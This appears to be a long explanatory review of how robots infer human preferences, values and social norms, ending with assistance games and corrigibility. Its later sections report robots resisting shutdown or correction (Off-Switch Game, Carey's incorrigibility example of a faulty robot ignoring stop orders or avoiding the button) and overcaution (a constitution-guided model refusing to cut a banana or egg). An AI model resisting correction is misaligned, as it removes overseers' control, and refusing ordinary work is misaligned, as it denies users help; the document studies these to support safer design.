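- When a choice is hard, it helps the person to make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best.
- It understands that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them.
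- It respects other people's preferences and values, so it may refuse to help with harming them.

They add that developers already do something like this. The people whose ratings train language models mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard, helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than whether they personally like it.

Defenders of the preference approach can reply that the model of the person needs improving, not replacing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, improve it by treating people as still learning what they like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming for better-informed preferences is a partial solution. But not every change of preference comes from learning. If Maya comes to care about tidiness after years of living with Tom, her new preference is different from her old one but no better informed. Russell also lists this as an open problem, and asks whether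 a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. Neither side has worked out an answer yet.

Another reply is that the ideal is too vague to implement. IRL comes with equations and working code, whereas "respect her values" does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give definitive criteria and that society will have to decide on them. The 2025 follow-up by Edelman and colleagues describes its own richer models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. This is a serious weakness for anyone who has to ship a robot next year, but the ideal already rules out treating Maya's 2.9 as a measure of what she values.

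The workshop paper *Position* (2026) also rejects aligning AI with people's combined preferences, but it proposes an objective minimum standard based on what people aspire to when they reflect, such as an AI that is honest rather than validating. A fixed standard would avoid endless negotiation, but somebody would still have to decide what people aspire to, and those who disagreed would have less say.

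Standards can also make an assistant overbearing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses the idea that role standards may sometimes override preferences. A robot that decided Maya "really" valued a tidy kitchen could then nag her every night. A sensible compromise is what Kirk and colleagues call "personalisation within bounds", which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes as letting people adjust a system to their liking as long as they don't break certain community rules or values. Maya would then decide whether the robot does her dishes, and the standard would stop it from repeating to Tom what she says about him.

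### When people in a household want different things

So far the record has covered one person, but several people usually share a sink. Suppose Maya is normally the last one in the kitchen and prefers leaving the dishes by 2.9. Tom goes to bed early, but on the few evenings when he is last, his choices imply that he prefers a clean sink by 4. Adding the two preferences gives a net 1.1 in favour of washing up. A robot that treats the household as one person and looks only at the sink will infer a strong preference for leaving the dishes, because the state of the sink mostly reflects what the last person in the kitchen wanted.

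Telling the two people apart doesn't fully solve the problem, because the numbers 2.9 and 4 may not be in the same units. Both assume a β of 1. If Tom chooses more consistently than Maya, with a β of 2, his preference is only 2, and the total becomes 0.9 in favour of leaving the dishes. Their choices alone can't show which total is right.

The traditional argument for adding preferences up comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone's preferences, and the machine's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. It also assumes that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The machine's score must then be a weighted sum of the individual scores:

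household score = w₁ × Maya's score + w₂ × Tom's score

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a fair judge would imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people affected.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem applies most naturally to what people want for themselves, but machines often collect other kinds of preferences. If Tom washes up only because Maya likes to come down to a clean kitchen, his behaviour partly reflects her preference, so adding his preference to hers counts hers twice.

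They favour standards that everyone affected could agree to, and under such standards some claims may be enough to rule an action out. Their example is a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy the stories, but the copyright owners could reasonably refuse. In the kitchen, if mould on old plates sets off Tom's asthma, the robot should treat that as settling the matter rather than weigh his breathing against Maya's free evenings.

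Agreements can be unfair as well. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that existing norms and group preferences may encode domination or harm, and that designers should distinguish describing a pattern from endorsing it. If Maya does all the cooking and washing up because Tom's family has always expected it of women, everybody following the rota doesn't make it a good standard for a robot to enforce.

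A robot can still learn something from traces left by several people. Shah and colleagues suggest treating a room as the work of people with different goals who share some background conditions, such as not breaking vases. The robot can then reasonably guess that whatever everyone leaves intact reflects those shared conditions. Actions that one person takes and another reverses are harder to interpret. A sink that fills every evening and empties every morning could mean an agreed division of labour or a long-running quarrel. Shah and colleagues also propose that when inferred and stated wishes conflict, the robot might tell the person and ask, which would be wise when shared traces are ambiguous too.

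### Two tests for moving from intention to value

**Does the inference still predict what the person does when constraints change?** The five explanations predict the same behavior on ordinary nights but different behavior on unusual ones.

| Explanation | Revealing change | What Maya then does, if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a free evening | Any of those below | Goes on leaving the dishes |
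| Habit | A move to a new home | May start washing up |
| Tiredness | A week off work | Washes up |
| Division of labour | Tom goes away | Washes up |
| Broken dishwasher | A repair | Loads the dishwasher |

Suppose each explanation starts at 20%, and 100 ordinary nights leave the probability of the breakdown explanation unchanged. Someone then repairs the dishwasher. The robot expects Maya to clear the sink on 90% of nights if the breakdown was the reason and on 5% if it wasn't. Seeing the sink clear one night raises the probability that the breakdown was the reason to 82%, and a second clear night raises it to 99%.

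A negative result is harder to interpret. Maya may have grown used to leaving the dishes while the machine was broken, so a few dirty sinks after the repair wouldn't rule out the broken machine as the original cause. Several explanations may also be true at once. The robot can't send Tom away to see what happens, so it has to wait for changes that happen on their own.

An inference that passes this test is good evidence of a preference, but that preference may still not be a value. Someone might scroll through their phone until two in the morning wherever they live and whatever job they have. A robot could predict this perfectly even if the person hates doing it.

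**Does the person endorse the inference when they see it?** The robot could tell Maya that she seems to prefer a free evening to a clean sink, then ask whether that is accurate and whether she is happy with that preference. These have to be separate questions because the most informative answer is that she does have the preference and wishes she didn't.

Maya's answer is also only indirect evidence of her values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so asking her about the dishes may change what she thinks of them. If the robot's score depends on satisfied preferences, it can also raise that score by persuading her that dirty dishes are fine, since that preference is easy to satisfy. A builder could reduce the risk by having the robot present the other explanations alongside the one it rates most likely, and ask again some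 weeks later.

People may also endorse what they have merely adapted to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how preferences adjust to the options available. A woman who has washed the dishes for her whole family since childhood may sincerely say that she likes it. The first test helps the second here, because her answer is stronger evidence if she repeats it after somebody else has done the dishes for a month.

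Existing work covers parts of both tests. The Danish car-tax calculation concerns the right kind of change, but it becomes a test only when someone compares it with what buyers then do. Villin and colleagues checked learned rewards in new environments, but only with simulated demonstrators. Merker and colleagues came fairly close to testing endorsement when they showed people what a robot had learned from them, but their aim was to get better demonstrations, not to ask whether people approved. Ramachandruni and Chernova's raters judged somebody else's preferences rather than their own.

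None of these studies records a robot's predictions before a change in real people's circumstances and then shows those people what it inferred about them. Participants should be asked both whether each inference is accurate and whether they accept it. A few dozen households would be enough for a first study, with a dishwasher repair as the change. The share of inferences that people call accurate but still reject would give a rough idea of how often a robot that infers only preferences gets people's values wrong.

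## Recognising social norms nobody has stated

A robot that knows exactly what one person wants still has to work out which ways of getting it are acceptable. Suppose Ana asks an office robot for a cup of tea. The cup nearest the kettle has Ben's name on it, and the plain ones are in a cupboard down the corridor. A robot that has learned only Ana's reward function will take Ben's cup, because she gets her tea sooner and may not care whose cup it is. Ben would care, but Ana's behaviour contains no evidence of that, so better inference about her won't help. The robot has to recognise the norm from the scene, in this case from the name on the cup.

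The clues to these norms are ordinary. A name on a cup indicates an owner, and so does its place beside somebody's keyboard. People standing one behind another at a counter, rather than scattered around the room, are a queue. Someone standing alone is a better person to ask for directions than two people facing each other in conversation. A closed door suggests knocking first, but an open door isn't always an invitation to enter, as with a bedroom in a friend's house. A modern vision model can detect nearly all of these clues, but it is harder for an agent to treat them as relevant when its task is to make tea.

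### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, a robot could reach the goal with or without breaking a norm, and the instruction mentioned only the goal. The planner received a first-person picture, a copy with each object numbered, and a list of available actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone, knocking or waiting. Like Casper, it had to work directly from the scene and the request.

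The researchers scored the actions in each plan, so a planner that wrote about politeness but then jumped the queue got no credit for what it wrote. They ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene under three conditions: with no reminder, with a broad one such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule.

Without a reminder, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of the 1,650 trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. The broad reminder raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%. Even when told the rule, the planners reached the goal and followed the norm in only 50.6% of trials.

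The table gives the percentage of trials in which the planners followed the norm, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | What signals the norm | No reminder | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a road | A marked crossing | 37 | 43 | 39 |
| Collect a parcel | People standing in line | 9 | 35 | 32 |
| Ask for directions | Two people talking, another free | 69 | 74 | 93 |
| Take a toy from a yard | Somebody in the way | 38 | 90 | 97 |
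| Answer a family member | The person is across the room | 33 | 31 | 75 |
| Wash hands | A running tap | 21 | 57 | 53 |
| Mop a floor | The mop has a usual place | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Eat some bread | A dirty bowl and a sink | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Find a friend's ball | It is in someone's bedroom | 1 | 17 | 71 |
| Get a drink at a friend's house | The drinks belong to the friend | 56 | 93 | 100 |
| Rest during a walk with a grandparent | Few places to sit | 7 | 32 | 49 |

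The average combines several different problems. In three of the tasks (the tap, the mop and the bowl), the norm requires the robot to do something after it has completed the goal. Without a reminder, compliance averaged 7% in those tasks and 31% in the other eight. The planner decides when a task is finished, so it may stop once the floor is clean. A builder could probably fix much of this by having the robot check, before it stops, what it has moved, dirtied or left running.

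For crossing the road, by contrast, telling the planners to use the crosswalk hardly helped. They evidently had trouble turning the rule into a route, perhaps partly because the list of actions lets a planner move to an object but not follow a path.

Stating a rule can make a robot too timid. When the task was to ask for directions, stating the rule against interrupting raised compliance from 69% to 93%, but the share of trials in which the planner both complied and successfully asked somebody fell from 56% to 43%. In half of all trials with the rule stated, the planner respected the conversation but failed to get directions. Similar conflicts appeared across the benchmark. When a language model sorted the failures by cause, failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials to 12.5% once the rule was stated, while failures to balance the goal against the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.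 These labels are approximate, as they matched a human reviewer's in 97 of 120 cases.

### Where the failure lies

A planner might break a norm because it lacks knowledge of the norm, can't carry out a polite plan, or overlooks the facts that make the norm relevant. To distinguish these causes, Zhao and colleagues gave one planner, Gemini 3 Pro, several kinds of extra information. All figures are percentages.

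| Extra information | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| A broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| The rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| A norm suggested by a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

The description of the tap stated only that a tap was visible in the sink area and water was running. Plain descriptions like this raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule did. Gemini must therefore have already learned most of the norms, and could often act on them. Its failures came mostly from not recognising details in the picture, such as the running water, as reasons to change its plan.

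I would draw a slightly weaker conclusion than the table suggests, if only because choosing which facts to describe is itself a hint. A person who hears "the water is running" will wonder why anyone mentioned it, and the detail may influence a language model in a similar way. The description for the bedroom task included a more explicit hint, an instruction for the planner to consider whether it should enter.

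The low score for general norms is harder to interpret. The system searched NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 norms, using the instruction, the visible objects and the location. Nobody checked whether the five norms it returned were relevant, so the low score may be due to a poor search as much as to a planner that failed to use relevant norms.

The small trained model, NormPredictor, predicts which norm applies from a picture of the scene. It was right in 67.3% of scenes, but its 1,100 training images covered the same eleven tasks as the test, so it might not recognise a norm outside that set. Correct predictions also didn't always lead to success. In the bedroom task, NormPredictor identified the norm 94% of the time, but Gemini found the ball without breaking the norm in only 16% of trials.

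The scoring also rewards inaction. In the drinks task, a planner counts as following the norm if it takes nothing, even if it never asks for a drink, so the last column of the table is the best guide to useful behaviour. The scenes are short and synthetic. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that each one has a solution that satisfies both checks, but they report no scores for people, and many human guests would probably leave the mop out. Newer models may do better than these three.

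### When norms conflict

A real scene often involves several norms at once. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. A model has to choose the best action and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Cooperation favours going straight in to help, while safety favours keeping a distance. The best answer is to get to dry ground first.

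The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 25.3% for always choosing the same option. Without the video it scored 22.1%, so it couldn't work out the answers from the wording of the questions alone. The models tested date from mid-2025. The human score also partly reflects the study's design, since two people checked each question and the researchers settled any disagreements.

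Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. This is probably the same failure that NormAct describes, although NormAct locates the main problem in identifying visual evidence. A model can detect that a tap is running but fail to infer that it should turn it off. As models improved, a larger share of their remaining errors came from ranking one norm above another, which resembles the shift in NormAct once planners had the rule.

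Retrieving five examples from similar situations for GPT-4o raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. A robot may therefore benefit more from worked examples that match the scene than from a list of general norms.

### Safety benchmarks and robot constitutions

Some norms protect people from injury, and Google DeepMind has concentrated on these. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests common-sense rules too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They also generated *constitutions*, which are written rules that a model receives along with each request:

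1. A model looks at an ordinary photograph from a robot or a person at work and proposes a hazard to add, such as a small child beside the robot. An image generator adds it.
2. The model invents good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
3. A merging process goes through the rules and keeps each one only if it adds something new and doesn't conflict with the others.
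4. A language model imagines a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule to cover it. It can repeat this many times.
5. People review and edit the result.

The robot's model then checks whether an instruction violates the constitution. The table shows how often its judgments matched people's. In the adversarial test, the prompt told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

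| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline figure of 84.3% depends heavily on the adversarial test. In normal use, the long constitution did about 4 percentage points better than having no rules, and a two-line constitution did just as well. The long one is also roughly 300,000 characters, which is slow for a robot to process and more than most owners will read. Its advantage is that specific rules leave less to the judgment of a model that might be compromised.

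Rules can also make a model too literal. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let a user cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

One of the generated constitutions includes a rule to respect other people's privacy and property, which would cover Ben's cup. NormAct suggests that having such a rule in the prompt may not be enough. But its planners improved a lot after even a vague reminder, and Sermanet and colleagues explicitly ask the model whether each instruction breaks a rule. A separate check of every plan before the robot moves therefore seems worth trying, though neither study tested one on norms like queueing or ownership.

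*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the benchmark, which uses text, video and images. In September 2025, the three leading models identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on video, with gaps of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The models also had to point to objects that a particular robot could handle safely, given limits such as the weight it can lift. They broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

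*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July model outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model can stop a humanoid when someone approaches and resume work once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is unsure. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), still tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, as it could in many kitchen tasks.

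A robot could do well on all these safety tests and still take Ben's cup.

### Learning a rule from many people

A robot could infer social rules from what people do instead of being given them in writing. Suppose it sees Carla walk past Ben's cup and fetch a plain one. She may be following a rule against using other people's cups, or she may find his too small.

Say that without a rule, 30% of people would avoid the cup for lasting reasons of their own, and that with a rule, 95% would avoid it. The robot gives the rule a prior probability of 10%. After it has seen *n* different people avoid the cup, the odds in favour of the rule are

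odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.95 / 0.3)ⁿ

Seeing Carla avoid the cup once raises the probability that a norm exists to 26%. Seeing her avoid it a hundred times raises it no further, because a lasting dislike of the cup would also make her avoid it every time. If five different people each avoid it once, the probability rises to 97%. More observations of one person help the robot learn that person's reward, but it needs to observe more people to learn a norm.

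The two kinds of inference also lead to different behaviour. A robot that fits a separate reward to each person will conclude that five people dislike the cup, and might clear it away as unwanted. It can't predict what a sixth person will do, and it has no reason to avoid the cup. A robot that infers a rule expects newcomers to follow that rule and can follow it too.

Suppose a robot has seen five people avoid a cup with Ben's name on it and has inferred a rule against taking it. If a sixth person takes the cup, the probability of the rule falls to 72%. If that person is Ben, the probability shouldn't fall at all, so the robot has to consider rules with exceptions for owners. It also has to rule out other reasons people might avoid the cup. Everyone would avoid a cracked cup, for example, so the robot could check whether they also avoid other cups with names on them.

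*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that don't know a group's rules but assume that most others follow a shared set of them while pursuing their own desires. The agents infer prohibitions and obligations from compliance and violations. In simulation, newcomers learned an existing group's rules quickly, and groups that began with different beliefs about the rules came to agree.

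All of this took place among software agents, so it shows that the inference can work when its main assumption holds, but not that it works in an office. Robots that learn from one another might also agree on a rule that no person in the building follows, so designers should probably exclude other robots' behaviour from the evidence.

### Norms that vary between groups

The calculation above depends on the prior, which comes from the designers' data. If the rule about cups is rare in that data, the robot might start with a probability of one in a thousand. Watching five people then raises it to only 24%, and it takes eight to pass 90%. Most households have fewer than eight people, so a robot whose data came from a different culture may never learn the local rule by watching.

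Pooling data from different places can also hide a norm completely. If everyone takes their shoes off at the door in half the homes and nobody does in the other half, removing shoes looks like a matter of personal taste in the combined data. The robot has to learn both the rule and which group it belongs to.

The benchmarks have this problem too. EgoNormia's videos cover a range of cultures, but everyone who judged them was in the United States. Its score therefore partly measures agreement with Americans about how people elsewhere should behave. Zhao and colleagues warn that NormAct's norms aren't universal either. One of its rules gives priority to the elderly, so a planner fails if it sits down before offering a grandparent the seat, even though some grandparents would be insulted by the offer.

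Sermanet and colleagues regard the ability to edit written rules as a main advantage, and they don't propose a universal constitution. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever people are near, but a hospital robot that did this would be useless. In another of their demonstrations, rules protecting living things led the model to reject cutting an egg. They don't count this as a simple mistake because, they note, people disagree about it too.

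### The privacy cost of watching people

To learn the rule about cups, the robot had to watch five people who hadn't asked it for anything. Ana may have agreed to let a robot observe her, but her colleagues and visitors probably didn't. The methods in earlier sections collect a lot of personal information. HomeBody stores images of a whole kitchen, and RoboOmni listens to a family's conversation over dinner. If a robot records who goes into which bedroom to learn which rooms are private, it breaks that privacy norm in the process.

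Researchers can avoid some of this by using synthetic data. Zhao and colleagues note that their synthetic scenes avoid collecting identifiable recordings but are less realistic and varied. A robot in a real home doesn't have that option, but it can limit what it collects. In the cup example, observing the first five people raises the probability of the rule from 10% to 97%, and observing the next five adds less than 3 percentage points. The robot could stop watching after the fifth person, delete the recordings and keep one sentence about leaving named cups alone.

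That sentence doesn't identify anyone, while a reward function fitted to Carla is a profile of her. An agent can therefore store norms with less risk to privacy than preferences, at least in a large office. But in a home with two people, a rule such as "don't run the vacuum cleaner before noon" reveals who sleeps late.

Processing video inside the robot would also help, since the recordings needn't leave the building. Parada describes a version of Google's robot model that runs without an internet connection, but that version controls movement. Developers use Google's online services to access the model that interprets scenes and plans tasks. Smaller models that could run on the robot have tended to be worse at this kind of judgment, so owners who keep their video at home may, for now, have to accept a less perceptive robot. When Jindal and colleagues tested two smaller versions of GPT-5,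 the smaller versions were 19% and 17% less accurate than the full model at recognising severe risks.

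## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Once a robot has estimated what a person wants and which ways of getting it are acceptable, it still has to decide whether to act. Suppose a man is assembling a shelf and holds out a hand without looking up. The robot estimates a 70% chance that he wants the screwdriver and a 30% chance that he wants the hammer. It can fetch the screwdriver, ask him which tool he wants, or wait.

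### The value of fetching, asking and waiting

Say that the right tool saves him 10 seconds, the wrong one costs him 20, and answering a question costs him 3. If *p* is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, the average values in seconds are:

- fetching: 10 × p − 20 × (1 − p)
- asking, then fetching the right tool: 10 − 3 = 7
- waiting: 0

Fetching is better than waiting only when the robot is more than 67% confident in its guess, and better than asking only above 90%. At 70% confidence, the robot should ask, even though its guess is more likely right than wrong, because fetching would save only 1 second on average.

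A mistake costs 20 seconds and also forfeits the 10 that the right tool would have saved. The robot should therefore ask rather than fetch whenever

(1 − p) × (benefit + harm) > cost of the question

Here that is 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is more than 3. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the robot is fetching medicine and a mistake is as bad as losing 2,000 seconds, it should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure. If the man is on the phone and a question takes 12 seconds of his time, asking is worth −2, so the robot should fetch the item if it is more than 67% sure and otherwise leave him alone.

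Asking is worth 7 only if the robot always understands the answer. If it mishears one answer in ten, asking is worth 4, and fetching becomes the better choice once the robot is more than 80% confident. But some answers, such as those that repair a learned reward, stay useful for months and so justify a bigger interruption.

Waiting is worth more than 0 if the man is about to reveal what he wants. Suppose that in half a second his hand will move towards one of the tools, with an 88% chance that it is the one he wants, the same probability as for the steps in the kitchen. The delay reduces the possible saving to 9.5 seconds. The movement has a 65% chance of supporting the robot's guess that he wants the screwdriver. If it does, the robot's confidence rises to 95% and it can fetch the screwdriver. If the hand moves towards the hammer instead, the robot can still ask. The average value of this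 plan is 7.4 seconds, slightly better than asking straight away.

### Why averaging over goals never leads to a question

Planning for every answer and movement that might come next quickly becomes impractical. Many systems simplify this by assuming that the robot will know the goal for certain at the next time step. For each goal, the robot works out how well each action would turn out on that assumption, then averages the results, weighted by the goals' probabilities. Researchers call this QMDP or hindsight optimisation. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) applied it to robots that people steer, and CLIPS uses it too.

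The shortcut is good at finding actions that are useful under several goals. If a robot is unsure whether a person wants tea or coffee, fetching the tea loses 5 seconds on average, using the figures above. Filling the kettle might save 4 seconds whichever drink the person wants. A robot that averages over the goals therefore fills the kettle, and it has lost nothing if the person then asks for coffee.

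But with this shortcut, the robot never asks a question. In the shelf example, waiting half a second scores 9.5, based on the assumption that the robot will know the right tool by then, while asking scores only 7. Any question with a larger penalty than a brief delay scores lower than waiting. The robot repeats this calculation at every step, so if the man keeps his hand out, it will stand there indefinitely.

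*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) acknowledges that the method does poorly when a robot needs to seek information. Both papers defend using it for shared control because the user steers continuously and so keeps providing evidence. That reasoning doesn't apply to a household robot whose owner is reading in another room. A builder could still use the method to choose the best physical action, then separately compare the value of that action with the value of asking, using the robot's current probabilities.

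### Calibrated requests for help

All of these thresholds depend on the robot's confidence being accurate. If a robot is 95% sure of guesses that are right only 80% of the time, it will expect fetching to save 8.5 seconds on average when the true figure is 4, and will fetch when it should ask.

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), sets the threshold from data instead of trusting the model's confidence:

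1. A language model lists several possible next actions, like the options in a multiple-choice test, and gives each one a score.
2. The builder tries this on practice scenes where the right option is known, and notes the score it received each time.
3. The builder picks a target, such as 90%, and finds a cut-off that the right option met in at least that share of the practice scenes, with a small margin.
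4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that meets the cut-off. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks for help.

The statistical method behind this is *conformal prediction*. With 19 practice scenes and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the second-lowest score that the right option received in those scenes. If the cut-off is 0.25, a robot that scores the screwdriver at 0.6 and the hammer at 0.3 keeps both and asks the man which he wants. If it scores them at 0.8 and 0.15, it keeps only the screwdriver and fetches it.

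The options the robot keeps will then include the right one at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's scores are, but a worse model will make the robot ask more questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) reduced unnecessary questions by having the model consult worked examples of ambiguous instructions before scoring the options.

The guarantee holds only if new scenes are like the practice scenes, and only on average across all scenes. The success rate could be below 90% in the home of someone with unusual habits, who is most likely to need the robot to ask. The guarantee also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so a builder would have to set a stricter target for medicine than for screwdrivers.

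### Assistance games and the reason to accept correction

The shelf calculation scored the robot's choices by how much time they saved the man. Assistance games generalise this idea. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined them as games with two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action. Both then receive the same reward, which comes from the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function.

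The robot's objective is therefore fixed from the start: it has to serve the person's reward function while still learning what that function contains. Careless use of inverse reinforcement learning could instead lead the robot to mistakenly adopt the function as its own. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should bring them coffee rather than want coffee itself.

In such a game, the person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she does what is best for her at that moment, she makes two paperclips. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes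 that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that a robot is learning from them may therefore act differently from people who are just doing a task, and standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for this.

Assistance games are hard to solve exactly because the robot has to plan over its own future beliefs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game, in which the person and the robot both learn strategies close to the best available.

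*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan, which it can carry out at once, giving the person no chance to intervene. It can also announce the plan and let the person switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off.

Suppose the robot plans to clear the man's workbench. It estimates a 0.7 probability that this would be worth 10 to him and a 0.3 probability that it would be worth −20. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets him decide, and he always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 6 by deferring to him, without being programmed to value obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is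 never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If the man decides wrongly 5% of the time, a robot that is more than 97% sure of its plan expects to do better by not letting him interfere. Sometimes it would be right, as in the researchers' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to nursery. But a robot with unjustified confidence would reach the same conclusion.

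Making every robot very unsure of itself isn't a good solution, because it would then do little without approval. In simulations, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot is wrongly certain

The off-switch result depends on the robot having a sound model of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when that model is wrong. A robot is considering a plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and the person knows which. A robot with the right reward formula takes an order to stop as a sign that the plan is worth −50, and stops. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus. The faulty robot believes that the plan is worth either 2 or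 54. An order to stop may change its estimate of which value is correct, but it will go ahead in either case.

The fault and the harmful plan coincide 5% of the time, which reduces the person's payoff by 2.5 on average. The plan can never gain more than 2, so the person is better off without this robot, whatever orders they give. As with the woman who was heading for the back door, the robot doesn't consider the possibility that is actually true.

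Carey then supposes that the robot must obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. The person now gains 0.9 on average. This still fails if the faulty robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the situations where the button works. Carey argues for designs whose safety depends on one small, carefully checked component rather than on an entire model of human preferences being right. For a household robot, that suggests a stop button that acts directly on the motors, independently of the robot's beliefs about what the person wants.

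*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes ranking compliance with a shutdown order strictly above helping, so that no amount of help can outweigh compliance. According to the paper, this rule is easier to apply than a general ban on harm because what counts as compliance is much clearer than what counts as harm.

It seems reasonable for a robot to obey "stop" without question but treat an order like "bring the blue one" as strong evidence of what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares a blindly obedient robot with robots that use a person's orders to learn their preferences. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot that learns those preferences can do better for them than one that always complies. However, this advantage can disappear if the robot's model of the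 person is wrong.

A robot can also resist correction when its list of goals is complete. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Both shapes start with the same two blocks, so the robot can safely place the second block without knowing which shape the person wants. After that, the wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

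Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 30%. The person puts a block at the side, which someone building the wide shape would always do and someone building the tall one would do half the time. The probability of the wide shape therefore rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. Putting a block on top instead would have made the wide shape impossible. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, no move by the person can prevent this mistake. Increasing β doesn't help, since a block at the side is perfectly sensible for both shapes.

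Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume people choose their moves with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to put a block on top, because the robot would then be sure to finish the shape correctly. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape. If the person is fully rational, this works whatever probability the robot initially gives each shape, unless it is already completely certain, and it leaves the person no worse off.

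This result was checked by calculation and not with people. Robot designers should be cautious about it, because someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't think strategically may still put a block at the side, and this robot would then build the wide one. In the example, people can communicate only by placing blocks. At a real table they could say "no, wider", so the robot should also listen for spoken corrections.

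### Help that nobody requested

The man with the shelf signaled that he needed something by holding out his hand. A robot that offers help unasked must also decide whether the person needs help at all, which is usually not the case.

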